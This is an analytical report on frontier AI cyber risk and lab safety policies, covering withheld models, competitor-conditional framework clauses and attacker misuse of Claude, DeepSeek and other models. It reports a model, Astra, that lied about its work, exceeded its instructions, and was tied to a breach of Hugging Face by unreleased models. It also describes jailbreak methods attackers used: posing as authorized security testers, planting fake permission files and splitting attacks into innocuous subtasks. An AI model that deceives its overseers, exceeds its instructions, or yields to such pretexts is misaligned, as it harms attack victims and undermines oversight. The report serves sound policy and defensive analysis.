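The case is good evidence that a leading developer can give up an imminent release despite competitive pressure. OpenAI didn't bring GPT-6.1 Astra back when Moonshot introduced K3.1 Pro. But OpenAI's next model was already well advanced, which made waiting easier than it would be for a company with nothing else close to ready.

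OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence about safeguards against misuse. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the customer may be the first to suffer, so OpenAI had some commercial reason not to release it. Much of the harm from Astra's hacking ability would fall on strangers, and OpenAI responded to that ability by adding safeguards and preparing a release.

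In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but objects that a private company appears to have made the decision alone. This objection applies even if the decision was correct, because the public learned about the problem from the company that found it and depends on the same company to find future problems.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

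In November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests.

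The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. A third option was to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell narrower products built with them, for example in science or mathematics. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

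Mills doesn't say what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. The fear about profit is also a prediction about executives, not a report of a decision they have made. The article does establish fairly well that both companies had stronger models than they were selling and that staff were arguing about whether to release them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the week before, had described separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even if this put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

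The Hugging Face hack supports Anthropic's last point because, as Mills notes, unreleased models were responsible. Keeping a model internal stops outside criminals from buying access to it, but the developer can still use it to speed up its research and build a lead that rivals can't see. Withholding a model may therefore look like restraint to the public while adding to the pressure on competitors.

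### Does restriction serve the companies that restrict?

One version of the critics' charge is that warnings about a dangerous model are good advertising. Masnick (2026), on the blog Techdirt, thinks the Mythos announcement was probably somewhere between extraordinary marketing hype and proper caution. People in the industry had told him the model was useful but "not magical".

Another version concerns competition. Lawfare observes that capable open-weight models undermine the leading American companies' business. That gives these companies an obvious incentive to lobby against them. Lawfare also repeats a claim by an Axios source "close to the Trump administration" that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The claim comes from a single unnamed source who may have their own interests, so it doesn't establish how often the lobbying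 happens or which companies are behind it.

The Stimson Center warns that less friendly companies could use Anthropic's precedent to control who gets access to AI and what answers people receive, though it doesn't think Anthropic acted maliciously.

Anthropic's treatment of distillation is the best case for examining mixed motives. When Fable 5 launched on June 9, Anthropic sent requests that looked like attempts to copy the model to the weaker Opus 4.8. It did not tell users about the switch, though it did notify them about other flagged requests. AI researchers objected that this misled users and hampered open research, and on June 11 Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible.

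Anthropic's classifier protects its sales by blocking others from copying its model through distillation. It may also protect the public, because another developer could release a distilled model without the safeguards, which was part of Anthropic's stated reason. Keeping the block secret serves both purposes, since a hidden block is harder to evade. We can't tell from the classifier itself which reason mattered more.

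The cost of a decision is a better guide to a company's motives. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos-class models for nine weeks and offered Glasswing's members up to $100 million in credits. OpenAI dropped a model that was weeks from launch. These decisions may have brought good publicity, but they also cost the companies something. Lobbying for a ban on open weights would cost a closed developer very little and remove some of its cheapest competitors, so its warnings deserve more suspicion when it seeks such a ban than when it restricts its own model.

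Closed developers' warnings are self-interested but may still be correct. CAISI, a government tester with no model to sell, found that GLM-5.2 never refused exploit work, which gives their concern some independent support. It also found that GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview in building exploits, so GLM-5.2 would have been a poor reason for an immediate ban.

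## Safety policies that loosen when a rival releases first

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections each would require. Eleven other companies had adopted similar policies by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI. Some of these policies contain a competitor-conditional clause, which changes the developer's obligations depending on what its rivals do, so one company's weak safeguards can become a reason for another to weaken its own.

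### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added a clause of this kind to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, and sets two levels of dangerous ability for each, High and Critical. A model with High hacking ability could, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For models at the Critical level, which Astra reached in September 2026, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

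Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It set four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
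4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company require weaker safeguards, but not drop them entirely, if a rival has released a dangerous system or has only developed one. The ban on dropping safeguards makes the clause a little narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the clause is broader in covering systems that are only developed, since both Fortune and OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describe a rival that releases its system. Outsiders would find it very hard to check a claim about a competitor's unreleased model.

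The condition about severe harm is less strict for hacking than it looks. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. An adjustment could lead to many more ordinary ransomware attacks and the resulting harm could still be well below that threshold.

A developer can also easily stay more protective than a rival that publishes its weights. Z.ai can't monitor or ban anyone who runs a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2, so OpenAI could remove most of its classifiers, keep a few account checks, and still offer more protection than Z.ai does.

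OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but without the clause it doesn't have to announce an adjustment or show that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee.

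### How small additions become a large total

The clause relies on the idea of marginal risk, which counts only the harm a release adds. Suppose one weakly protected hacking model causes 60 units of harm a year, two together cause 75, and three together cause 80. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible because many people who want such a model will already be using the first one.

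| Weakly protected models available | Total harm per year | Harm added by the latest release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 75 | 15 |
| 3 | 80 | 5 |

Under a policy that allowed any release adding less than 20, the first developer could not release its model, but the next two could. The last could truthfully say that its release added only about 6 percent of the total.

If attackers can use the three models interchangeably, withdrawing any one of them lowers the harm from 80 to 75. Each developer can therefore say that its decision accounts for 5. Those shares add up to 15, leaving 65 unattributed, even though the three developers could prevent all 80 by withdrawing their models together.

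The developer that goes first can use the argument too, if it expects a rival to release a month later anyway. If only the rival released, its model would cause 55 units of harm over the rest of the year (11 months at an annual rate of 60). If both release, the total is 73.75 (5 in the first month and 68.75 afterwards). Going first therefore adds 18.75, instead of the 60 it would add if the rival never released, and that is just low enough to pass the test. The rival can say that its release adds only 13.75, because the other company's model will already be out. Both releases pass, partly because each company expects the other to go ahead.

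The same reasoning can lower the standard of protection across an industry. Suppose three developers have safeguards that score 9, 8 and 4 out of 10, and the two more careful ones have a clause like OpenAI's. The developer at 8 drops to 5, which is still more protective than 4. The developer at 9 now has two rivals far below it and drops to 6. Each drop adds little harm because attackers already had the model that scored 4. Both companies have also kept their promise to stay more protective than the rival they were responding to. But the average score has fallen from 7 to 5, and a newcomer at 2 could lead both companies to lower their safeguards again.

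A later release adds little harm only if it gives attackers little that they didn't already have. It may add much more if it is cheaper to use. AISI measured costs on hacking tasks that both models always solved, and at those costs $1,000 would pay for 80 tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and about 3,600 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A release may also add more harm if attackers can misuse the model without a jailbreak, or if it can break into systems that earlier models couldn't. If the third model in the example had any of these advantages, total harm might rise to 110 instead of 80, and its release would have added 35. So a developer can't estimate its marginal risk just by counting the comparable models already out.

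Measuring danger against a fixed date prevents some of this drift. OpenAI tracks harms that people could not cause without frontier AI, using only tools from about 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for one of its biological thresholds. A rival's release then can't make a dangerous ability count as ordinary, although it can still affect which safeguards a company requires.

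### OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026

A rival may already fit the description in OpenAI's clause. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model OpenAI treated as High for hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched it on short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did worse on long attacks, so it may not have reached the High level, but OpenAI had at least some grounds to look into it.

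OpenAI announced no such adjustment in its August statements on Astra and was tightening its requirements at the time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By August 18, it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

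OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed for the inference (running a trained model) that it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a fifth of the machine, but the figure does not cover all of OpenAI's computing. The monitoring still puts OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because a rival that skips it can do more with the same chips.

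However, these measures mostly protect against OpenAI's own models causing harm during training and testing, and one of those models had just hacked Hugging Face. A rival's careless release doesn't make that kind of accident less likely, so marginal risk would have been a poor reason to relax the measures. OpenAI's behavior in August is therefore weaker evidence about what it would do if a rival were taking customers with a less restrictive product.

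The clause's future is uncertain because OpenAI is revising the framework. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still using that month's version when it designated Astra Critical on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its new training practices as work in progress.

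### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required. Those safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rather than against criminal users.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model with High hacking ability also had what the framework calls long-range autonomy, the ability to work through long tasks without human direction. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident it had complied with the law.

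The table's safeguards column requires protection against misalignment, without exception, for any model rated High for hacking capability that OpenAI uses internally on a large scale. The phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears in the risk column, as part of the description of how a model might escape OpenAI's controls. This gives OpenAI's interpretation some support, because the safeguard presumably exists to deal with that risk.

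The Midas Project's reading is still the more natural one. Someone checking what OpenAI has to do would look in the safeguards column, and OpenAI could have added the exception before releasing the model. The charge that OpenAI *released* the model without required safeguards is less precise, because the rule in the table concerns large-scale use inside the company.

In this dispute, OpenAI arrived at a weaker requirement by interpreting its policy narrowly rather than by relying on a rival's behavior, so it didn't have to meet any of the four conditions in its competitor clause.

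### Anthropic changes its starting point

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause training or delay a release if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. But the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe.

Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024. It could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in urging the US government to act.

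On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety policy (version 3.0). The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic promises to keep its existing safeguards, including classifiers, meant to stop its models from helping with known chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only an industry-wide recommendation.

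Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real. Governments had acted slowly. One company might be unable to provide some of the protections needed for future models. RAND, a research institute, had described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

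The new policy adds a collective action argument that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict requirements and could lower them if its competitors didn't match them. Now it starts from more modest requirements and will add stricter ones only if its competitors do or it has a clear lead. OpenAI's clause still works the old way. The difference matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the starting requirements then stay in force.

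### What depends on competitors in version 3.4

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026. Its Appendix A contains three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
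| Strong evidence shows that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

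All of these would make Anthropic do more. But neither promise to delay applies when a rival with weak safeguards is close behind, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all of its competitors have strong protections. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match the others. In the two-developer game, conditional promises can keep both developers careful, but they are much less effective when a third developer ignores them.

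The policy also doesn't define "soon". If the strongest rival were four to seven months behind, as the best open-weight models have been in hacking, Anthropic could reasonably argue that this does or doesn't count as soon. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but that leaves the decision to the company.

The promises to delay cover only highly capable models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that are a plausible cause of AI progress doubling in speed. A model could be extremely good at hacking without meeting either condition.

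Hacking isn't one of the policy's risk categories. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. So when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, the policy did not require it to, and would not have prevented it from releasing the model more widely.

Anthropic added rules for using the marginal-risk argument. If it considers the industry-wide risk high but proceeds partly because its own models add relatively little, it must explain how its models and protections compare with competitors' and how much the comparison influenced its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern Anthropic, must approve the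 report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

This is a better check than the one in OpenAI's clause, which requires a public acknowledgment but no board vote. But Anthropic still gathers most of the evidence itself, and its board can change the policy after consulting the trust. Version 3.4 of the policy was the fifth in less than five months.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

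Google DeepMind set a more general condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It reasoned that some protections do society much less good if other developers with equally capable models don't use them. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. Google DeepMind included none of OpenAI's conditions, such as announcing a change or keeping its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

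Under Meta's framework from the same month, a rival's release could make Meta's own model seem less dangerous. The framework focused on catastrophic outcomes that would be "net new", meaning that people could not bring them about with existing tools and resources, and those tools might include a similar model that a rival had already released. OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's but prevented this by excluding frontier AI from the tools it compares against.

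### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in February, telling Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, told TechCrunch that Anthropic had dropped its most important safety promise. He blamed AI companies for lobbying against regulation and asking the public to trust them instead.

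Even if Kaplan is right that pausing alone would achieve little, Tegmark could also be right that the companies helped create the situation. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that there is a collective action problem, but they think that, by its own logic, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more concerned about trust. He credits Anthropic with admitting the change openly, before it had to break the old commitment in practice. But he argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder. He cites an exchange in which a critic doubted that the policy made clear when the company would pause, and Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, rebuked the critic and said the conditions were "very clear".

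Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and the text included the exception for careless rivals. That is a fair defense against the charge that it broke a binding contract, but a weaker one against Zvi's complaint, because employees had encouraged people to treat the promise as firm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also that people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

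Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. In their view, Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading companies if it had kept its promise and paused. If it had kept the promise but used the exception, it would have had a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that Anthropic change the policy openly and report more.

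They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that the company took the danger seriously, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

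In Appendix A, Anthropic promises a delay if it is clearly first to a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case for the model's safety. Zvi therefore overstates one part of the change when he writes that Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach dangerous thresholds unless others make explicit commitments. His description is more accurate for less extreme models.

Zvi also worried that pointing to a less careful rival would become an excuse to go ahead at almost any level of risk, and promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six days after he published this, Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview to the public, which meant giving up sales. This only partly counts against his prediction, because Anthropic kept using the model itself, supplied it to selected partners and continued to develop new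 models.

Williams and Freund's biggest concern about other companies is that they will treat Anthropic's change as permission to weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. OpenAI's rewrite of its April 2025 framework will be an early test, because that framework still starts from the stricter requirements.

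## What attackers gain from a capable model with weak safeguards

To benefit from a working exploit, an attacker still has to reach a target that runs the vulnerable software, get in, find something valuable, take it and turn it into money or intelligence. A capable model with weak safeguards adds the most harm when it helps with a step that used to hold attackers back.

The most detailed data identifying those steps come from misuse of a closed model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

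| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Hiding malicious code or files | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defenses | 55% |
| Moving from one computer to others in the network | 6.5% |

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare, and few used it to move around inside a victim's network. Claude may have been bad at that or refused to do it, or most of the attackers may never have reached that stage. Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to classify, so the shares don't describe all misuse of Claude, let alone of other models.

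### How models help at each stage

Models can now do much of the tedious searching for flaws. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, whose AI agents examined the software in network equipment around the clock. One workflow found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group still had to obtain each product's software and test its ideas in a lab.

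Many attackers don't need to find a new flaw. The operations Anthropic studied relied mainly on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of chat logs and other files that attackers left behind, describes an operator who had found 814 file-sharing programs open to the internet, most with the default password. The operator used AI to run servers, but Talos found nothing that tied the AI use directly to the break-ins.

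Models also make exploits quicker to build. A French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties and media had Claude write and debug an exploit for an undocumented WordPress flaw in a single session. The exploit worked on at least four websites. But an exploit is useful only against targets the attacker can reach that run the vulnerable software, so a model that is better at writing exploits doesn't lead to proportionally more victims.

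Breaking into systems partly involves trying many possible ways in, which suits a machine. One criminal linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. These searches and a similar one on GitHub led to most of that person's confirmed breaches.

An attacker's success rate can be very low, but this matters less when a model does the work, because each failed attempt takes almost none of the attacker's time or money. One operator in the Talos study had a list of 9,180 internet hosts, and the recovered files contained data from 54 targets, about 0.6 percent. Another tried some 1.9 million passwords against a website without a single successful login.

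An attacker with a capable model can move fast after breaking in. In one breach Anthropic investigated, a criminal went from a single stolen developer key to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

Reliability is still a problem at this stage. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an April 2026 intrusion in Mexico in which the attacker's actions showed the trial and error of working with a language model. Failed commands waste the attacker's time and can give a security team more chances to notice the intrusion.

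Models can help attackers avoid detection too. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products recognized its malware and rebuild it until the products no longer did. This defeats defenses that look for known malicious files, but a company can also look for unusual behavior, such as an employee's account copying a whole database at night.

People still mostly controlled the final step of profiting from the attack. Anthropic found that they chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. A model can sort stolen files quickly, but the attacker still has to find a buyer or persuade the victim to pay. One Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a company and asked $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, though this doesn't show that anyone paid.

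Leaving these choices to AI can backfire. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone attacker in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents and told them not to ask questions. The agents passed over a Honduran military base, a potentially valuable target, because they decided it was out of scope.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

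The group got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defenses. Its software also split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude, so each request looked harmless. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

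Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on patterns such as the speed of requests, which reached several operations per second. The estimate covers only what Anthropic could see, so any work the group did without Claude would lower the share. Because it measures effort, it also gives little weight to decisions that people made in a few minutes, including which organizations to attack and what to steal.

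Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The model's refusals had failed, but Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. Safeguards on a closed model do not guarantee that it won't be misused, even by an attacker who relied mainly on lying about having permission.

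### What a provider can't see

If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no provider could have spotted the campaign. Victims might still have found the intruders, but each would have seen only its own network. Anthropic could see an operation against 30 organizations at once and warn those that hadn't noticed anything.

Attackers can hide on closed services too. The French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely through stolen API keys, credentials that let a program use a model at a customer's expense, so the hacktivist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. A ShinyHunters associate used one stolen key for about three weeks. Using stolen keys hides the attacker's identity and delays a ban, but the provider still has the requests and can find the pattern later, as Anthropic did.

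Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running them privately, and the company can keep records and close accounts if it wants to. Attackers have more reason to use a host for the largest models, because those need expensive hardware.

Criminals might avoid that cost by using someone else's machines. Vicens (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, Reuters, January 2026) reported that thousands of servers were running open models outside the major platforms' controls, and that researchers had found hundreds of cases with the guardrails removed. The researchers said hackers could easily take over such computers.

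Without a provider's records, investigators depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike, a security company, could study four hacking groups in 2026 because all four had left their AI systems exposed on the web. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and models whose developers look for misuse and publish what they find.

### Which models attackers used in 2026

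The best evidence that attackers combine closed and open-weight models comes from four hacking groups that CrowdStrike reported on. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a WIRED article, describes attacks between May and August. The groups mostly used Claude, along with versions of DeepSeek, and got past the safeguards of both. They often said they were doing authorized security tests, and many added files to the agent's working folder that appeared to prove it.

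A Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 health care organizations in Argentina. It used one AI agent as a supervisor and another to carry out the steps. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia, reaching Claude through a reseller's proxy in China.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that the groups took advantage of differences in safeguards between models, including models from the same company. He also said that the attacks used no new exploits and that the groups almost always used older models. They were looking for preventable weaknesses at scale, so they had less use for the exploit-writing skill that made Anthropic withhold Mythos Preview.

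Other investigators have identified models with varying precision:

| Attacker | Models identified | Effect of refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group attacking Argentine health care (Bot Mutiny) | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | The group got around them |
| Group attacking Brazilian and Colombian governments (Bot Mutiny) | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek Chat | The group got around them |
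| Lone operator in Taiwan (Acronis) | Unnamed commercial models, then local models with refusals removed | The commercial models refused to attack |
| Operator targeting Telegram apps (Cisco Talos) | An unnamed censored model, then an uncensored one | The first model refused, and the second complied |

The security company Gambit found that an attacker had used Claude and ChatGPT to breach Mexican government systems. According to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*, Claude recognized the work as malicious and resisted at first, but the attacker eventually got past its resistance. When the attacker had trouble with Claude, they used ChatGPT instead, for example for advice on moving through a network. Switching between two safeguarded services seems to have been enough, without a downloaded model.

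State hackers have also used an open-weight model. VPN Central's *Threat Actors Use AI Tools for 30-Minute Domain Compromise in 2025*, citing CrowdStrike, links the Russian group Fancy Bear to malware that sent requests to Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached Qwen2.5 through Hugging Face, an outside service, so the hackers weren't strictly running the model privately.

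In July, Microsoft described how the Russian espionage group stole data and delivered malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later described the same method and reported that the group used Claude to run much of the wider campaign. Having two independent accounts makes the hotel attacks more certain, but of the two companies, only Anthropic has records of what Claude did.

Many other reports don't establish which models attackers prefer. VentureBeat (2026) mentions a Russian-speaking group that used commercial AI tools to breach more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks, but doesn't name the tools. According to Uren, the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies warned in June that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks. Their warning is about the overall trend and could be true whether attackers use closed or open models.

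### Novices, organized criminals and states

Novices gain the most from a model that never refuses. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out that causing serious damage used to take skill, while beginners could only run tools that others had written. AI now lets people do things they don't know how to do.

A beginner needs help at every step, which gives a model with safeguards many chances to refuse. One operator in the Cisco Talos study knew little about programming but seemed to control nearly 2,000 hacked Android televisions and wanted to use them to flood websites with traffic. The model built the basic tool, but then began treating the requests as suspicious and repeatedly resisted fixing it, whereas a model that never refuses would have kept helping.

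Beginners can't always tell when the model is wrong or what to do next. BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* examined AI hacking tools sold on criminal forums and found that the tools could plan a whole attack, although some steps wouldn't work. A buyer who can't interpret the output will probably get stuck.

Uren describes an attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let the agent work out the technical details. He thinks Qwen 3.6, which people can run on their own computers, could now do the same. The Taiwanese operator's experience is a partial counterexample, because the operator's local models were less effective and ran short of computing power. Uren could still be right about simple attacks, or about better local models than this operator had.

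Anthropic and Cisco Talos disagree about how much an attacker's skill still matters. Anthropic says that state hackers and criminals now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. Talos found that skilled attackers built impressive systems while unskilled ones got poor results.

Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Guru and colleagues gave every banned account a risk score and found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the score, which means skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in the other components. But the score measures how worrying the misuse is, including how much the model contributed. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, and a novice can get a lot of dangerous help and still fail.

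Organized criminals probably gain the most from running a model privately. They already know how to choose victims and demand payment, so a model that supplies labor removes a limit on their business. They also need the model to work for weeks without interruption. AISI estimated that each successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $42. Even if a real attack is many times more expensive, it would still cost far less than a typical ransom demand.

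Criminals' behavior suggests that they highly value access to good models. Anthropic describes a market in stolen API keys and groups whose only goal is to get them. One criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never succeeded. These criminals would have little reason to go to this trouble if a freely downloadable model worked just as well.

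States could get most of the capability anyway by hiring skilled hackers, paying for hardware and adapting an open-weight model themselves, so refusals are a minor obstacle for them. Monitoring matters more, because a provider that spots a campaign can reveal its targets, tools and methods.

The Chinese and Russian espionage groups nevertheless used Claude, even though Anthropic might notice. They must have thought Claude's quality or convenience was worth the risk. As open-weight models catch up, states will have less reason to take that risk, and the public may learn less about what they are doing.

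### Separating weak safeguards from better models

The share of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first half of their study to 56.1 percent in the second. These users were all on Claude, so they didn't need a model with weak safeguards to become more dangerous. Better models and better software for running them as agents are likely reasons. The researchers acknowledge that Anthropic may also have become better at finding serious attackers.

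Industry figures have a similar problem. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that activity by attackers using AI grew 89 percent in 2025, but some of them would have attacked anyway and just adopted a new tool. CrowdStrike also found, according to SiliconANGLE, that in the first half of 2026 attackers began using a published exploit within 48 hours in 88 percent of cases. But in its threat hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) notes that the trend towards faster exploitation began before frontier AI models appeared, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

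The clearest evidence about refusals comes from attackers who switched models partway through. The operator targeting Telegram apps spent a long time arguing with a censored model, then moved to an uncensored one that did the work quickly. In at least one case, the operator's agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. Because the attacker and the goal stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison of two unrelated attacks. But the two models may have differed in skill, and Talos doesn't name them.

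The Taiwanese operator's case shows that safeguards can help even when an attacker has an alternative. Commercial models, including Chinese ones with open weights, helped build the system but refused every request to find or exploit flaws. The operator then had to use the weaker local models, which made many mistakes. The campaign still led to confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, and medical data was stolen. The refusals seem to have made the campaign less effective without preventing it.

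It is hard to say how often refusals have this effect. Several models asked the Taiwanese operator for proof of permission, and Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter would have satisfied them. In most of the cases Talos studied, attackers just claimed to have permission and the model complied. Good safeguards may therefore stop attackers who don't bother to lie well, which is useful but much less so than stopping determined ones.

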